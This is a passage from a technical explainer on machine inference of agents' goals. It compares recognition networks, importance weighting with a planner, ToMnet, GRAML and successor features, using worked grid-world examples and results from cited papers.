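The first term contains the posterior, which is hard to compute, but the term doesn't depend on the network, so training doesn't require computing it. The second term requires only pairs of goals and behavior. Since P(x) · P(g | x) equals P(g) · P(x | g), the computer can generate each pair by drawing the goal first and then simulating the behavior, which is easier than the reverse order. Step 4 reduces the second term for one pair at a time.

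The grid with the key and the cup shows why this works. Suppose the computer simulates 10,000 agents starting at S, half seeking the key and half the cup. About 2,437 of the key agents and 117 of the cup agents will go west twice and then north. The key agents make up 95.4 percent of this group, which matches the posterior from Bayes' rule. A network that gives the key a probability of 0.954 has an average loss of 0.19 on these agents, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.32 for an overconfident 0.999.

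In a large environment, most sequences of actions will occur only once, so the network can't learn by counting how often each goal produced a given sequence. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) explains that each simulation supplies a single sample from the posterior for the behavior it produced. The network compensates by generalizing across many similar cases. It also trains mostly on common behavior, so its proposals are likely to be worse for behavior that is rare in the simulations, which may include agents wasting their only key on the wrong door.

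### Correcting the network with the planner

The observer draws goals from the network's output, plans for each one, and gives each draw the importance weight

w = P(g) · P(x | g) / q(g | x)

The network determines which goals the observer tests, and the planner supplies the likelihood P(x | g) used to compare them. For example, given an agent's moves west, west and north, a badly trained network might assign the cup a probability of 0.9. The table shows the average result when the observer draws 1,000 goals from this network.

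| Goal | Network's probability | Draws | Likelihood from the planner | Weight of each draw | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | 0.1 | 100 | 0.487 | 2.44 | 244 |
| cup | 0.9 | 900 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 12 |

The key has 244/256 of the total weight, or 95 percent, as it should. (The observer solves only two planning problems here, because it can reuse the likelihood when it draws the same goal again.)

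The same thing happens for any network that gives every possible goal some probability. Per draw, the average weight that goes to goal g is

q(g | x) × P(g) · P(x | g) / q(g | x) = P(g) · P(x | g)

The network's probability cancels. With more and more draws, the shares of the total weight therefore approach the exact posterior.

If the network gives the key a probability of 0.001, the result is still correct in the long run. But ten draws will all be cups 99 percent of the time, and the observer will then conclude that the key is impossible. In the other 1 percent of cases, a single key draw has a weight of 244, and the observer becomes almost certain of the key. If the probability is zero, the network never proposes the key, so more draws don't help.

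The training objective gives some protection against this because it strongly penalizes the network for ruling out a goal that a simulated agent has. If the agent wants the key and the network gives the key a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9, compared with 0.05 for a probability of 0.954. As Dax and colleagues explain, minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction could leave the network with only one of several plausible answers. But the protection covers only the goals in the simulations. A network with one output for each pair of blocks can't propose a goal that involves three blocks.

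An observer could also guarantee convergence by drawing some goals at random. If a tenth of the draws come uniformly from 45 goals, each goal has a probability of at least 0.0022 on every draw. Finding a goal that the network had missed could then take about 450 draws on average, and planning for all 45 would be much quicker. With a short list of goals, the guarantee therefore has little practical value, and the method's usefulness depends on whether the first few draws are good.

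Training the network reduces the same divergence that determines how many samples the observer needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that this number is roughly e^D, where D is the divergence for the behavior in question, so reducing D by 0.69 roughly halves the number of samples.

The weights also give some warning when the network is doing badly. The sample efficiency is the effective sample size divided by the number of draws, so it is 1 if all the weights are equal. *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that low efficiency has revealed data unlike anything in the training set in gravitational-wave research. A similar check could alert an observer to an unfamiliar environment. High efficiency is weaker evidence that the network is doing well, because it shows only that a few samples don't dominate the total weight (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026,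 *Beyond Effective Sample Size*).

Whether an efficiency is good depends on how much computation it takes to test a hypothesis. *BilbyFlow* (2026), a program for analyzing gravitational waves, treats 1 percent as good, or 100 draws per useful sample. In inverse planning, 100 draws could mean solving 100 planning problems, more than checking every goal on a list of 90 would require.

Importance weights can't correct a wrong model of the agent, because the simulations and the likelihoods both come from that model. The captcha solver had the same problem with its model of images. It recognized at least 91 percent of simulated captchas of every type, but at first fewer than 10 percent of real ones from Wikipedia and Facebook. After Le and colleagues adjusted the simulated fonts and noise, it recognized 81 percent of the Wikipedia captchas and 42 percent of the Facebook ones. They recommend making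 a simulator too varied rather than too narrow. For inverse planning, that would mean simulating agents with a range of search budgets, heuristics and error rates.

### Helping and hindering on a grid

*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) tested this combination of a network and a planner on problems in which agents reason about each other. The first environment, Construction, is a 20×20 grid with ten colored blocks. One agent, Alice, wants to put two particular blocks next to each other, which gives 45 possible goals. A second agent, Bob, wants either to help or to hinder her, but he doesn't know which blocks she wants. An observer watches both and must judge after every step whether Bob is helping or hindering.

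To judge Bob's actions, the observer has to work out what Bob believes about Alice's goal. Carrying a block toward Alice is helping only if Bob thinks she wants it. Exact inference considers all 45 goals for Alice under both of Bob's possible intentions, for a total of 90 hypotheses.

Jha and colleagues used a recognition network to propose goals for Alice and kept both possibilities for Bob. Planning was by breadth-first search. They compared four methods on 100 simulated episodes:

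| Method | How it chooses Alice's goals | Does it plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | tests all 45 | yes | the reference, with 90 hypotheses |
| Network and planner | draws them from the network | yes | comparable accuracy with 6 hypotheses |
| Uniform proposal | draws them at random | yes | much lower accuracy |
| ToMnet | doesn't represent them | no | poor accuracy |

The comparison with the uniform proposal shows how much the network contributed, because the rest of the method stayed the same. ToMnet, a neural network design that Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018, here learned to classify Bob as helping or hindering directly from examples. Its accuracy improved more slowly over an episode than that of exact inference or of the network combined with the planner, and it leveled off at a lower value.

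On its own, the proposing network identified Alice's goal only about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for random guessing. Jha and colleagues conclude that a proposal doesn't need to be highly accurate as long as it is better than uniform. This is too general, because their network was nearly eight times better than chance, and a proposal only slightly better than uniform would save very little.

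Six hypotheses were enough despite the network's low accuracy. If the six include both of Bob's intentions, as the 90 do, the network proposed only three goals for Alice. Three proposals that are each right 17 percent of the time include her true goal only 43 percent of the time. The method must often have been right about Bob even when Alice's true goal was not among the hypotheses. This is plausible because the final question has only two answers, and different goals for Alice can lead to the same answer. If Alice wants the yellow and teal blocks, a hypothesis that she wants yellow and red still explains why Bob would keep the yellow block away from her. Six hypotheses might be far too few if the observer had to predict which blocks Alice would pick up.

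Adding more hypotheses hardly changed the accuracy, but it brought the probabilities closer to those of exact inference. An observer with more alternatives to compare is more likely to notice that another hypothesis explains the behavior equally well. In one episode, Bob picked up a block that he could have been either bringing to Alice or taking away from her. The method became less certain at that point, and its certainty recovered when Bob's later moves showed that he was hindering her.

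The method draws new goals after every step and evaluates them on all the behavior so far. Jha and colleagues found that this worked better than a particle filter, because the network's proposals improved greatly as it received more of the episode. A particle filter would have kept some of the poor early proposals.

### Cars at an intersection

The second environment was a simulated road intersection with three cars. Each driver wants to go straight, turn left or turn right, and can't see cars that are outside the driver's field of view or hidden by buildings or other cars. A driver can accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or honk. The observer has to predict a car's next action, which may depend on what its driver thinks another driver has noticed. For example, a driver who wants to turn left may honk at an oncoming car whose driver seems unaware of the danger.

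Here the hypotheses included drivers' beliefs about the positions of other cars as well as their goals. Exact inference needed 72 particles, while the network and planner reached comparable accuracy with nine. The uniform proposal and ToMnet both did significantly worse. ToMnet never correctly predicted a honk, and its accuracy fell sharply late in the episodes, when the cars were close together and had to react to each other.

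Jha and colleagues trained the networks in stages. The first network learned to infer the positions of cars that a driver couldn't see. They used it to simulate simple drivers, and trained a second network on their behavior to infer goals. They then used both networks to simulate drivers who reason about other drivers, and trained another goal network on the results. Only the first stage needed exact inference to simulate its drivers, because the later stages used the networks already trained. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, they add that each further level of reasoning needs only one more network.

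### How new were the test environments?

In Construction, the blocks and agents started at random positions in every episode, so the network had to work with arrangements it had never seen. But the training episodes used the same kind of random arrangement, and the grid size, the effects of actions and the set of possible goals stayed the same. The results therefore show that one network can work on many layouts like those it was trained on, without retraining for each one.

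The driving experiment included two harder tests, each with 100 episodes. One added a fourth car, although the networks had trained only on scenes with three. The other had three cars, but one driver was inattentive to the others. The method still did significantly better than the uniform proposal and ToMnet in both tests. In the test with an inattentive driver, its accuracy fell slightly when it used a quarter of the possible hypotheses, but its probabilities moved closer to those of exact inference.

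Adding a fourth car changes the environment only modestly. The road and the physics of driving stayed the same, and the extra car fitted the existing input, which described the scene as eight lanes with room for two cars in each. The inattentive driver changes the agent rather than the environment. The observer may have handled this partly because its hypotheses already included drivers who were unaware of a nearby car, and they behave much like a driver who isn't looking.

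Neither experiment tested transfer, as in the moved-wall example, where the observer infers a goal in one environment and predicts the agent's behavior in another. All the inferences and predictions concerned the episode the observer was watching. With the moved wall, the recognition network would only help infer the goal in the old environment, and the observer would then run the planner on the new map to make the prediction. The network might leave out a goal that makes no difference in the old environment but matters in the new one, such as visiting a particular cell before fetching the key.

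### When does training pay for itself?

Let C be the number of planning problems that the computer solves for training, K the number that exact inference solves per query, and N the number that the observer solves per query with the network's help. A query here means inferring the goal behind one observed trajectory. The network saves K − N problems each time, so it has paid for itself after

C / (K − N)

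queries. If training takes 50,000 planning problems (an assumed figure) and each hypothesis takes one, the numbers from Construction give 50,000 / (90 − 6) = 595, so the saving starts with the 596th query. (This ignores the cost of adjusting and running the network itself.)

The next table applies the same figures to different situations. It shows the total number of planning problems, including training.

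| Situation | Exact inference | Network trained once | Network retrained for each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries in one environment | 9,000 | 50,600 | 50,600 |
| 10,000 queries in one environment | 900,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| 100 queries in each of 100 environments | 900,000 | 110,000 | 5,060,000 |

In the last row, a network that works in all 100 environments requires about an eighth as much planning as exact inference, but one that needs full retraining for each environment requires more than five times as much as exact inference. If adapting the network to a new environment took only 5,000 planning problems, it would save that much planning after 60 queries in that environment.

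The network needs retraining only for environments where the observer has to infer goals. If the observer watches agents in a familiar building and predicts what they will do in a new one, it can infer their goals with the old network and then plan in the new building for the few goals that remain.

The savings also depend on the number of possible goals. With only 20 goals, the network would save 14 planning problems per query and need about 3,600 queries to save as much computation as its training used. With 1,023 goals, it would need 50 queries, although it would probably take more training to propose good candidates from such a long list.

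The formula may overstate the network's benefit because it compares the network with exact inference, which requires a lot of computation. If a simple hand-written rule for proposing goals were as accurate with 20 hypotheses as the network is with six, the network would again save only 14 planning problems per query. Drawing new goals after every step, as Jha and colleagues did, also reduces the saving. If the network proposed 30 different hypotheses during an episode, the observer would save 60 planning problems instead of 84, and the break-even point would rise to about 830 queries.

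A training simulation can also require solving more than one planning problem. A simulated Alice acting alone plans for one goal, but a simulated Bob who infers her goal exactly has to consider all 45 possible goals, so 50,000 planning problems would be enough for at most about 1,100 simulations of Bob. In Construction, the network that proposed Alice's goals could learn from episodes in which she acted alone, so each simulation needed only one planning problem.

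An observer might still choose amortization even when it increases total computation, because training happens before anybody needs an answer. Dax and colleagues note that this can be critical when a result must guide a real-time decision. A self-driving car has only a moment to judge what another driver will do, but its manufacturer can spend weeks on training.

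## What is lost when the network's inference is not checked?

An observer with even less time can skip the planner and use the recognition network's output as the posterior. Inference then requires no planning, but nothing corrects the network's mistakes. In the earlier example of a badly trained network that favored the cup, the observer would go on believing that the agent wanted the cup.

A network's estimate of the posterior can be wrong because its output is too simple to represent the right posterior, because one network has to handle many cases, or because the observed behavior is unlike its training data. The last is the most dangerous, since the network can then assign high probability to a badly wrong answer.

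### Mistakes on familiar behavior

If the goals form a short list, the network can give each one its own probability, which is enough to express any posterior. This is harder when goals have parts. Suppose an agent in a kitchen is collecting either a kettle and a teapot or a grinder and a coffee press, and both are equally likely. A network with a separate output for each item can do no better than 0.5 for all four. Multiplying these outputs to get a posterior gives each of the two real possibilities a probability of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 and puts the remaining 87.5 percent on combinations that the agent doesn't want.

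Serving many cases with one network causes a different error, which Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, named the amortization gap. Let q be the network's output for one case, q* the best output of the same form for that case alone, and P the true posterior. Then

D(q ‖ P) = D(q* ‖ P) + [ D(q ‖ P) − D(q* ‖ P) ]

where D(q ‖ P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the output from the posterior. (The training objective in the previous section used the opposite direction.) The first term on the right is the approximation gap, the error that remains even with the best output of that form. The bracket is the amortization gap.

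For example, half of the training maps might have the gap in the wall at the western end and half at the eastern end. If the agent's first step from S is west, the key has a posterior probability of 0.63 on the western-gap map and 0.19 on the eastern-gap map. A network too small to use the gap's position would answer 0.49 on both maps, the share of key agents among all simulated agents that went west. The error comes from the network's size and not the form of its output, since a single number could be right for either map.

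Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in networks that compress images. The gaps are given in nats, and a gap of 0.69 nats corresponds to a factor of two in probability.

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Small photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On training images of clothing, widening the recognition network's layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. But on new images, a larger network did worse than one with a more flexible output, because it had overfitted. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) therefore recommends restricting the network's capacity, even though this widens the gap on the training data. The gaps could be quite different in size for goal inference.

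Overfitting also makes a network too confident. If the only simulated agent that took a certain long route wanted the cup, a flexible network can reduce its loss by giving the cup a probability of 1 for that route, even if most agents taking it would want the key. Regier (2026) explains in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* that the usual training objective rewards such extreme confidence on the training set. To correct this, Regier estimates the center of the posterior from one part of the simulations and its spread from the errors on another part. An observer could also simulate new agents for every round of training, but would then have to compute a plan for each one.

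### Why unfamiliar behavior leads to confident mistakes

The training objective doesn't penalize any answer, however extreme, about behavior that the simulations never produce. The network still has to return probabilities that add up to one, and it gets them by extending whatever rule worked in training.

On the original grid, each of the first two steps west multiplied the odds of the key by 0.787/0.468, or about 1.7. A network that trained only on maps with the gap in the west could do well by learning to multiply the odds by 1.7 for every step west and ignoring the wall. Suppose the observer uses this network on a much wider map with the gap in the east, where the agent walks ten steps west. The probability the network gives the key rises with each step and ends at over 99 percent. But on this map, each step west leads away from the key and toward the cup, so the correct probability is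 less than one in a million.

A planner that tested only the network's proposals might not correct this mistake, because the network would propose the cup about once in 180 draws.

*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortized inference, compares amortized networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is slower. Once a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler has converged, it gives the correct posterior for the assumed model, even if the model describes reality badly. An amortized network may give a different posterior when real data differ from the simulations it was trained on. The observer's inferences then contain the network's errors as well as the model's.

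*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) measured how much importance weights help on problems outside the training range, with more dimensions, more data points, or both. The table shows the time per problem and the error, a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical.

| Test problems | Network alone | Network with weights | Slow sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
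| More dimensions | 0.031 (0.02 s) | 0.024 (0.24 s) | 0.012 (308 s) |
| More data points | 0.027 (0.02 s) | 0.0013 (0.25 s) | 0.0025 (95 s) |
| Both | 0.040 (0.10 s) | 0.0039 (0.45 s) | 0.0052 (157 s) |

With more data points, the weights reduced the error to a twentieth and gave a better result than the slow sampler, but they hardly helped with more dimensions. They were also quick to compute, since the program tested 50,000 proposals in about a quarter of a second without planning for any of them.

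Other recent work tries to detect or repair the mismatch without a slow check on every answer. Many networks first compress the data into a few summary numbers. *BayesFlow 2* describes training these numbers to follow a bell curve across the simulations, so that an observation far outside the curve is easier to notice. This would flag strange behavior, but in the example above, ten steps west might not stand out if the network ignores the wall.

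Several repairs change the input to the trained network rather than the network itself. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) adjusts the summary numbers so that outliers in the data don't distort the network's inference. *MA-SBI* (2026) learns a correction to the observation from side information, such as a text description of the conditions. With this correction, the network did as well on one benchmark as a reference network free of the mismatch. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) uses real observations, for which the right answers are unknown, to learn how reality differs from the simulator.

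None of these methods was designed for goal inference, but they could be useful if real agents have different search budgets or heuristics from the simulated ones, because the observer may not know how they differ. A new map is easier to handle because the observer knows what has changed, and can either simulate agents on the new map for further training or plan on it for the goals in question.

### ToMnet and new mazes

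ToMnet, which did poorly at judging helping and hindering, was an early attempt to model agents without a planner in the observer. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018) built it from three networks. One summarizes the agent's past trips, and another summarizes the current trip so far. The third combines these summaries with the state of the maze to predict the agent's next action, the object it will take and the cells it will visit.

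In the experiments on goals, the researchers simulated agents in 11×11 mazes with four objects and randomly placed walls. Each agent had its own fixed preferences among the objects and found its routes by value iteration, so generating the training data required planning even though ToMnet did none. After seeing an agent make one trip, ToMnet predicted what the agent would do in another maze with different walls. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that the predictions qualitatively matched the agents' behavior.

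A network can learn how walls affect routes if it takes the map as an input and trains on many maps. ToMnet had this advantage over the moved-wall example's direct behavior model, which had seen only one map. But the new mazes on which ToMnet was tested came from the same random generator as its training mazes, with the same size, actions and kinds of object.

ToMnet also worked for new agents of the kinds it had been trained on. In one experiment, it learned from 120 neural-network agents. Some were blind, some could see nearby cells but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. It then predicted the behavior of 120 new agents of the same three kinds and inferred each one's kind from its past trips.

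ToMnet was worse at predicting unfamiliar kinds of agents. In a simpler experiment, agents chose directions at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. After training on agents that each nearly always moved in one direction, ToMnet predicted more erratic agents less accurately. An exact Bayesian observer with the same mistaken expectations made similar errors, so a planner would not have removed them. Training on both kinds of agents improved ToMnet's predictions.

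In another test, objects sometimes swapped places while an agent was looking elsewhere. The agent kept heading for the old location, and ToMnet predicted that it would, though it somewhat overestimated how much a distant swap would affect the agent. The pattern was the same when ToMnet's training data contained no swaps, so a network's predictions don't always fail on unfamiliar events.

### Desires and beliefs on a fixed map

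ToMnet's internal summaries don't have separate parts for an agent's desires and its beliefs. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) presents a network whose summaries do, and compares it with an observer that uses inverse planning.

The simulated pedestrians walk around a fixed map with 24 destinations, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. On each trip, a pedestrian picks a category according to its preferences, then picks a place in that category that it believes is open and takes a nearly shortest route there. Every place is open, but in most of the belief patterns the pedestrian wrongly thinks that three to five are closed.

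The network infers desires from ten past trips, and beliefs from those trips together with five recent ones. For instance, someone who has stopped going to a favorite café may think it has closed. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only the inferred desires, the inferred beliefs and a summary of the current path, a restriction called a bottleneck. Training used 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians with eight belief patterns, and the simulator supplied the true desires and beliefs as labels.

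The planner-based reference uses the pedestrian's past visits as a prior over destinations. Its likelihood is a Boltzmann formula that favors steps toward the destination and closely matches how the simulated pedestrians move. The reference therefore has a close approximation of the agents' behavior built in, which the network has to learn. The next table gives the percentage of trips for which each method's top-ranked destination was correct, on two belief patterns absent from training.

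| Method | 25% of path | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-based reference | 24.8 | 34.0 | 48.3 | 94.4 |
| Network with bottleneck | 19.4 | 34.4 | 47.9 | 51.9 |
| Same network without bottleneck | 16.3 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 43.6 |
| Network that sees only the current path | 12.5 | 25.8 | 40.4 | 42.5 |

The network with the bottleneck was as accurate as the reference when the pedestrian was halfway along the path, but it was still wrong almost half the time when the pedestrian was standing at its destination.

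Doering and colleagues attribute part of this failure to pooling. The network averages over all positions on the path, which dilutes the last one, and nothing in its input marks the end of the trip. On trips with familiar belief patterns, its accuracy fell from 58.5 percent after nine tenths of the path to 55.6 percent at the end. Pooling can't explain the whole difference, because the reference was already ahead after nine tenths, at 67.7 percent. The researchers also point to the reference's knowledge of how pedestrians move.

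Unfamiliar beliefs account for very little of the gap. With familiar patterns, the network's final score was 55.6 percent and the reference's was 93.1 percent, almost as far apart as in the table. Most of the loss therefore comes from how the network handles ordinary trips. A planner could correct many of these mistakes by checking whether the path is a sensible route to the predicted destination.

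The network without the bottleneck received the same data and the same training on desires and beliefs, but predicted the destination from its raw internal summaries. It did worse in the table but better in a further comparison with five training runs per network, where it was right 25.3 percent of the time and the network with the bottleneck was right 19.6 percent of the time. The two were about equal when the simulated pedestrians had more false beliefs. The bottleneck has no clear advantage in accuracy, and Doering and colleagues value it mainly because it lets them edit a desire or a belief and see how the prediction changes.

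Editing desires had a strong effect. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's inferred desires halfway along the path with an equal preference for every place in another category, the total probability of that category rose by 0.34 on average. With a more realistic set of desires, averaged from the network's own inferences, it rose by about 0.15.

Editing beliefs had a much weaker effect. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. In the simulator, pedestrians never head for a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have dropped to zero. The network had learned only that closed places are less likely destinations.

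The inferred beliefs were also poor. The network correctly classified 76 percent of the places as believed open or believed closed, but a rule that always answered "open" would have scored about 86 percent. The network did identify some of the places believed closed, which this rule never would. Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point.

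Doering and colleagues also checked the edited predictions against the simulator. They gave the simulated pedestrian the same new desire or belief and let it choose a destination again. The network's top prediction matched the pedestrian's new destination in only 6 to 22 percent of cases.

These tests changed the pedestrians and their beliefs but not the map, so the network could learn the routes between 24 known places once and use them in every test. The results don't show how the network would perform if a street closed or a destination moved. The reference would only need its distances recalculated. The network also has a fixed set of 24 outputs, so it can't predict a trip to a new destination unless somebody changes its design.

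### Recognizing new goals from examples

A network can avoid a fixed list of outputs by comparing the agent's behavior with examples. Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, train a network to turn each sequence of states and actions into a list of numbers, v, so that sequences leading to the same goal have similar lists. The similarity of two sequences is

similarity = exp(−Σᵢ |vᵢ − v′ᵢ|)

which is 1 if the lists are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Training uses pairs of sequences from simulated agents, with a label for whether they share a goal. To recognize a goal, the observer compares the agent's behavior with at least one example for each candidate and picks the most similar.

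Adding a goal requires an example but no retraining. A person can provide the example, or a planner can generate it, which took about 75 seconds per goal in grid mazes. A learned policy that takes the goal as an input (a goal-conditioned policy) produced the examples for a set of goals in 36 seconds in a parking task and 87 seconds for a robot arm. Training a separate policy for each of five parking goals took ten hours.

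Shamir and Mirsky compared GRAML with methods that judge behavior by learned policies. These methods trained a new policy for every goal in the mazes and used a single goal-conditioned policy in the other two tasks. The candidate lists had three to nine goals.

| Task | GRAML, first 30% of trip | Policies, first 30% | GRAML, whole trip | Policies, whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid mazes | 35% | 40% | 82% | 90% |
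| Continuous mazes | 51% | 50% | 80% | 84% |
| Parking | 43% | 42% | 89% | 71% |
| Robot arm | 45% | 35% | 92% | 95% |

Overall, GRAML was about as accurate as the policies, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between test problems. In the parking task, its accuracy rose with the number of training goals and fell with the number of candidates.

A later benchmark, *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025), compared GRAML with separately trained policies in all four of its tasks. After the first 30 percent of a trip, the policies were more accurate in three tasks than the version of GRAML that takes its examples from a person or planner: 90 percent against 79 for the robot arm, 100 against 93 for parking, and 57 against 40 in a maze with an obstacle. In a maze with four rooms, that version of GRAML was more accurate,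 at 75 percent against 56.

GRAML always picks the goal whose example is most similar to the agent's behavior, even when none is very similar. Its similarity scores aren't probabilities of the actions under a model of the agent, so they don't give the observer a posterior to use in another environment. The examples also depend on the layout, so if a wall moves, a person or program has to find new routes to use as examples.

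## Can a learned policy stand in for the planner?

GRAML and ToMnet use neither a planner nor Bayes' rule. An observer can also replace only the planner, using a network to supply π(a | s, g). The observer then doesn't have to search for routes while the agent is moving, and because it keeps Bayes' rule, it still has a posterior that applies in other environments.

### One network for every goal

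A goal-conditioned policy is a network that takes a state and a goal and returns a probability for every action. A goal-conditioned value function returns Q(s, a, g) instead, and the observer turns these values into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. The value function is more flexible, because the observer can change β without retraining. How often a policy makes mistakes depends on its training, and a policy rewarded only for reaching goals quickly may give almost no probability to the mistakes that real agents make.

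Scoring a goal takes one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) per observed step. Scoring 20 goals over 50 steps therefore takes 1,000 passes, or about 100 million multiplications if we assume the network has 100,000 weights. This saves nothing on the 10×10 grid with seven objects, where value iteration needed about 102 million updates for 20 goals. With 17 objects, value iteration needs about 105 billion updates, while the network still needs roughly 100 million multiplications, provided that a network of this size can still learn the task.

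One training run can serve many goals because a single trip can teach the network about several of them. If an agent sets out for the northern room but ends up in the southern one, its trip still shows how to reach the southern room. Hindsight experience replay, a common training method, relabels such trips as successes for the places the agent reached.

In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) used this method in a simulated four-room maze where any point on the floor could be a goal. Their goal-conditioned policy was nearly optimal across the whole maze after about 2 million training updates. A policy for a single goal took 200,000 to 300,000 updates in one run, but in a second run it still hadn't learned the task after 2 million. Going by the faster run, training separate policies for seven to ten goals would take as many updates as training the shared policy, which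 needs no more training for later goals.

These training curves measure how well the policies reach goals, not how well an observer can use them to recognize goals. In the earlier comparison with GRAML, however, an observer using goal-conditioned policies recognized most goals from complete trips.

A policy trained in one maze learns routes around that maze's walls. If a wall moves, the policy may score the steps of the new best route as mistakes. Elhadad and Mirsky suggest meta-learning as a next step, which would mean training on many environments so that the policy needs little extra training in a new one.

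### How small errors add up

A network's probabilities are never exactly right, and the observer multiplies one for every step. In logarithms, the odds between two goals are a sum:

ln [ P(g₁ | actions) / P(g₂ | actions) ] = ln [ P(g₁) / P(g₂) ] + Σₜ ln [ π(aₜ | sₜ, g₁) / π(aₜ | sₜ, g₂) ]

Suppose an agent walks 40 steps down a corridor that leads to both the key and the cup. The steps are equally likely under either goal, so the posterior should stay at 0.5. If the network overestimates the probability of each step under the key goal by about 10 percent, or 0.1 nats, the errors add up to 4 nats. The odds shift toward the key by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the posterior for the key rises to 0.98.

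Random errors distort the posterior much less because they partly cancel. If the error at each step is independent, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the total over 40 steps has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √40 = 0.63 nats. An error of that size multiplies the odds by 1.9, which would move the posterior from 0.5 to 0.65. An error that is the same for both goals cancels completely. Errors are dangerous when the network consistently treats one goal differently from another, for instance because one of them was rare in its training.

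The same error in a probability also matters more when the probability is small. If the network returns 0.76 for an action whose true probability is 0.80, the log probability is off by 0.05 nats. If it returns 0.01 instead of 0.05, the difference is again 0.04, but the log probability is off by 1.6 nats, as much as the bias in the corridor adds up to over 16 steps. An observer can limit this error by mixing a little random behavior into the policy, which keeps every probability above some minimum, but this doesn't remove a small bias that recurs at every step.

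A planner with the wrong model of the agent can also be biased, as sequential inverse plan search was when it assumed the wrong heuristic. But its errors come from stated assumptions that the observer can change, whereas a network's errors can differ for every goal and every part of the map. If a planner is available, the observer could use it to check the two or three most probable goals.

### Separating where a policy leads from what is rewarded

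Goal-conditioned networks handle goals that resemble the ones they were trained on. Successor features can handle new combinations of rewards without further training, because they store what will happen under a policy separately from how much the agent values it. Dayan introduced the basic idea in 1993, and Barreto and colleagues extended it in 2016.

A feature, φ, is something that can be counted along the way, such as steps taken or keys collected. The successor features of a policy are the expected totals of these counts, with later ones discounted by γ:

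ψ(s, a) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

If the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then the value of an action under that policy is the same weighted sum of the totals:

Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

For example, the observer might store three trips from S on the original grid, with the gap in the west. Each step subtracts 1 from a trip's value, and there is no discounting. The table shows the value of each trip for two agents, one that values only the key and one that also values the cup. The last two columns show what happens to the second agent when the gap moves to the east.

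| Trip | Steps | Value if key = 10, cup = 0 | Value if key = 10, cup = 5 | Steps after the wall moves | Value after the wall moves (key = 10, cup = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to the key | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| to the cup | 3 | −3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| to the cup, then the key | 8 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 3 |

The first agent should go straight to the key, and the second should fetch the cup first. The observer can work this out with a few multiplications and no planning. For goal inference, the observer would store such totals for every action at every state and use the weighted sums as Q-values in the Boltzmann policy.

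After the wall moves, the stored totals still give the combined trip a value of 7, although it now takes 12 steps and is worth only 3. The observer would expect the second agent to fetch both objects, but its best choice is to fetch the key alone. The stored totals reflect the old effects of moving north at the western end, and changing the weights can't correct them. Successor features also don't help if a new goal depends on something nobody counted, such as staying off a wet floor. In addition, the best trip for a new goal may not be among the stored ones.

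*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) uses a related idea to imitate an agent after a single demonstration. The system first explores an environment without rewards or demonstrations, repeatedly choosing a rarely visited state as its next goal and trying to reach it. From these trips, one network learns which states tend to follow an action. It is trained contrastively, which means that it is given a state and an action and has to pick the state that the system later reached out of a batch that also contains other states. The system uses this network to train a goal-conditioned policy, and another network learns to infer the goal of a trip.

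Given a demonstration, the inference network estimates its goal and the policy acts to reach that goal, with no further training. The inference network multiplies one factor for each step of the demonstration, so a consistent error could build up here too. But in the experiments, this form worked better in every environment than a network that took the whole trajectory as input at once.

Wantlin and colleagues stress that the observer must account for how hard each goal is to reach. In their model, the probability of a trip τ under goal g is proportional to

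exp(reward of τ under g) / Z_g

where Z_g is the average of exp(reward) over the trips an agent could take at random. Suppose a trip passes through a hallway and ends in an attic, and reaching the goal is worth a reward of 1. The trip earns the full reward whether the goal is the hallway or the attic. But if every random trip crosses the hallway and only one in 100 reaches the attic, Z is 2.72 for the hallway and 1.02 for the attic. With equal priors, the attic has a posterior probability of 0.73. Without the division by Z, it would be 0.5.

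A Boltzmann policy makes a similar correction at each step by dividing by the total over all available actions. Forward-backward representations, an earlier method based on successor features, omit the correction when inferring a reward from a demonstration. Wantlin and colleagues prove that this method can therefore copy the wrong behavior even if it has learned the best policy for every possible reward.

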